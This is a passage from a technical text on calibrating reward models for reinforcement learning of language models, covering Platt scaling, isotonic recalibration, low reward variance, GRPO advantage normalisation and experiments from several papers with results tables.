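Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran a test that separates the head from the features beneath it. Their reward model is a classifier that takes a question, such as whether an answer is correct, and uses a trained head to give the probability of each option. They compared it with a judge made from the same 27-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3.8, without the extra training. The judge's probabilities come from the likelihood of each option's letter as the next token. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the classifier.

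The test set, PPE, contains 5,120 language-model answers to questions in mathematics, science, code and other areas. About 47% of the answers are correct, so predicting 0.47 for every answer gives a mean squared error of about 0.25. Each method had 1,600 labels for fitting.

| Features from | Head | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | Next-token probabilities | 0.217 |
| Original language model | New head | 0.198 |
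| Classifier | New head | 0.177 |
| Classifier | Its own, recalibrated | 0.179 |

A new head on the original features closed about half of the gap, and better features closed the other half. Replacing the head on the classifier's features made almost no difference.

The same test would also work for a regressor whose scores are nearly constant. A developer can freeze the network, fit a new linear head to its last-token vectors, and check the predictions on held-out ratings. If the predictions are accurate, the features contain the information, and the fault lies in the old head or its training. If they are no better than a constant, a distributional head on the same features is unlikely to help much. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tabulate earlier work that uses predicted probabilities as rewards. They list one ordinal model as calibrated but not tested in reinforcement learning for a language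 model.

### Recalibration after training

Recalibration converts a trained model's scores without changing the model. The simplest conversion is a straight line, fitted by regressing ratings on scores. For the compressed model in the first worked example, the line is $-6+4r$, which turns 2.5 into 4 and 1.5 into 0. Fitting the two constants takes few labels, and the ranking stays the same as long as the slope is positive.

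A monotone map can be curved but never decreases. Isotonic regression, the usual method for fitting one, sorts the responses by score and averages neighbouring ratings wherever they are out of order. If responses scoring 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 have average ratings of 1, 3, 2 and 4, the middle two ratings are out of order, so the recalibrated scores are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. This method can correct a scale that is compressed only at its ends, but it needs more labels than fitting a line does. It also creates ties, which remove differences that a policy could have learned from.

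Neither map can give different values to equal scores, so neither can repair output collapse or within-prompt collapse.

A single linear correction can also fail to fix compression within prompts. A model may predict the prompts' average ratings correctly but halve the differences between responses to the same prompt. Stretching all its scores would then exaggerate the differences between prompts. The correction needs two slopes, one for each prompt's average score and one for the deviations from it, so fitting it requires data with several rated responses per prompt.

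#### A hundred labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrated probabilities with the two-parameter map known as Platt scaling:

$$p'=\sigma\Bigl(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\Bigr)$$

The parameter $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and $b$ shifts them. For the classifier's judgements of mathematics answers, $a$ was 1.04 and $b$ was −0.56. These values turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.85 and 0.5 into 0.36, so the original scores were mainly too high. For the untrained judge, $a$ was 0.72 and $b$ was −0.80, which turns 0.9 into 0.69. The researchers fitted both pairs of values to 1,024 labelled answers.

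They tested smaller samples on fixed data. One test was to judge whether each step in a set of mathematics solutions was correct. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on ranking, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Labels used | AUC | Mean squared error | Binned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
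| Untrained judge | 0 | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Untrained judge | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Classifier | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Classifier | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

With labels from a hundred solutions, the two models are almost equally well calibrated. The judge still has the larger squared error because it is worse at separating correct steps from wrong ones, which a monotone map can't change.

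A released pairwise model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a more extreme case. When Agnihotri and Kapoor passed its scores through the logistic function to get probabilities of being correct, the average on PPE was 0.90, while the true rate was 0.47. Such a gap is unsurprising because pairwise training does not fix the offset of the scores. Most of the visible error was in the scale, and recalibrating on a hundred labels reduced the binned calibration error from 0.455 to 0.073. The scores were still a weak predictor of correctness, with an AUC of 0.708 and a squared error after recalibration of 0.217, only about 13% below that of a constant prediction.

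A calibration map fitted to one kind of answer can also worsen calibration on another. The judge's map, fitted to mathematics answers, increased its calibration error in all four other subject areas, from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. The classifier's map reduced its error in all four, but the error on code was still 0.142. A hundred labelled code answers reduced that to 0.090. The labelled answers therefore have to resemble the responses that the reward model will score.

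### Low reward variance and slow optimisation

Compressed scores matter most for a policy that learns from them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a low reward variance slows this learning even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the time $T$ that a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount:

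$$T\ge C\cdot\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]\Bigr)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is over the starting policy's responses to a prompt $x$, the expectation is over prompts, and $C$ collects everything else. If the scores for each prompt move ten times closer together, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the limit rises by a factor of 4.6. The actual slowdown can be greater.

A policy learns by making high-scoring responses more likely at the expense of low-scoring ones, so when its likely responses all have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient can't grow quickly from there, so training is slow to leave the flat region.

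They tested the effect on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM standing in for human judgement. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from elsewhere. They also constructed a reward that ranks responses exactly as ArmoRM does but separates them less. After putting the rewards on a common scale, they measured the following:

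| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on half of each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| Same ranking as ArmoRM, less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with little separation raised the ArmoRM score more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the data, even training on ArmoRM itself raised that score more slowly than training on one of the imperfect models. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the ArmoRM score, though these correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

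High variance isn't enough by itself. In a second experiment with released reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the ArmoRM score did not rise to match. Longer training can also reverse the early advantage of an inaccurate reward. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

Razin and colleagues trained only pairwise reward models, but the theorem doesn't depend on how a reward model learned its scores, so it also applies to a regressor with within-prompt collapse.

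Low variance in the scores can also come from the policy, and recalibrating the reward model can't fix that. If only one in a thousand of the policy's responses is good and the rest are equally bad, the variance is tiny even with perfect scores. In groups of eight responses, more than 99% of the groups would contain no good response.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

A natural remedy for compressed scores is to multiply them. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this did not change their results, and they warn that it also magnifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. Many developers rescale scores anyway, as part of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and, in its standard form, gives response $i$ the advantage

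$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{SD}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table applies the formula to four invented groups of four responses.

| Group | Scores | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences, sound scores | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
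| Real differences, compressed scores | 2.2, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Equal quality, tiny random errors | 2.002, 2.001, 1.999, 1.998 | 0.002, 0.001, −0.001, −0.002 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Identical scores | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The division fully undoes the compression in the second row. It also enlarges the meaningless differences in the third row, so the policy learns from them as strongly as from the difference between an excellent response and a useless one. When the scores are identical, the formula is 0/0. Software adds a small constant to the denominator to make the result zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

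A regressor with uniformly compressed scores may therefore work well with standard GRPO. But one with near-complete within-prompt collapse could harm training, because its score differences within a group are mostly noise and GRPO gives every group the same weight regardless.

Dividing all groups by the same number avoids the problem. If a developer recalibrates the scores in the table with a slope of 10, the compressed group's distances become 2, 1, −1 and −2, while the noisy group's become only 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. Agnihotri and Kapoor take this approach in their experiments, using calibrated probabilities and a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean without dividing. The size of the scores then affects training again. Many methods also penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, and compressing the scores tenfold shifts the balance between reward and penalty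 as much as making the penalty ten times stronger.

### Calibration error and policy training

Two reward models can be about equally good at best-of-N selection and still train very different policies. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) reports such a pair among models that judge attempts to fix software bugs. Each model is a classifier that reads a whole attempt and gives the probability of a "yes" when asked whether it solved the problem. Selecting the best attempt with model A raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and with model B by 4.5. However, model A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of model B's. When the models were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, model A produced steady improvement, while training with model B became unstable and collapsed.

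In a later experiment, Shum and colleagues compared their final reward model with another that was poorly calibrated. A policy trained only on the final model's scores solved 33.0% of tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual and 31.3% in Terminal Bench. A policy trained with the poorly calibrated model solved 21.0% and 15.0%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of calibration. Models A and B both learned from 20,000 attempts, but the attempts came from different sources and included different proportions of successes. The poorly calibrated model in the later experiment learned from 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for the final model, and also had a lower AUC. A cleaner test would recalibrate model B with a strictly increasing function, which preserves its ranking, and then repeat the reinforcement learning.

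Shum and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a calibrated score gives the policy the same expected update as the true outcomes would. A constant score equal to the success rate is a counterexample. It is perfectly calibrated, but its expected update is zero because it gives every response the same score. Calibration is enough only if the score also captures the differences between responses that the policy could learn from.

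Another of their experiments shows how much calibration and ranking can diverge. They varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data while keeping its total size fixed, then scored attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves about 67% of the test problems.

| Successes to failures | Successes in training data | AUC | Binned calibration error | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
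| 2:1 | 67% | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The calibration error more than quadrupled from the first row to the last, while the AUC and the selection results barely changed. The change in base rate is a plausible explanation. A model trained on data with 11% successes will predict too few for a policy that succeeds 67% of the time, and the 56-point difference is close to the measured error of 0.541. If the base rate is the cause, adding a constant to the log-odds, as $b$ does in Platt scaling, would remove most of the error.

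If every score for a prompt is too low by the same amount, the error may do little harm in group-based reinforcement learning, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt don't cancel. A binned calibration error for the whole dataset doesn't show which kind of error is present.

#### Training a policy on calibrated scores

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with several rewards and kept all other settings the same. They recalibrated the classifier and the untrained judge on answers from other language models, then left the calibration maps unchanged during training. The table shows calibration errors on the policy's own answers during training.

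| Reward | Calibration error during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Untrained judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | – | 76.9% |

The classifier's scores trained the policy about as well as the correct answers did, and the random reward shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gain. But halving the calibration error made no clear difference. The 1.3-point gap between the two judges has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one run. The classifier also ranked answers better, so even a clear gap would not have shown that calibration was responsible. The researchers did not test the recalibration map by training a policy on unrecalibrated scores.

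One reason for the small gap is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so score differences within those groups don't measure correctness. The differences were not divided by the standard deviation, so small ones stayed small.

Calibration got worse when the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The classifier's average predicted probability of success was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Its calibration map came from answers of mixed difficulty and overestimated success on these harder problems. The classifier still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89. The resulting policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the correct answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating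 on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which would correct the average but could not improve the AUC.
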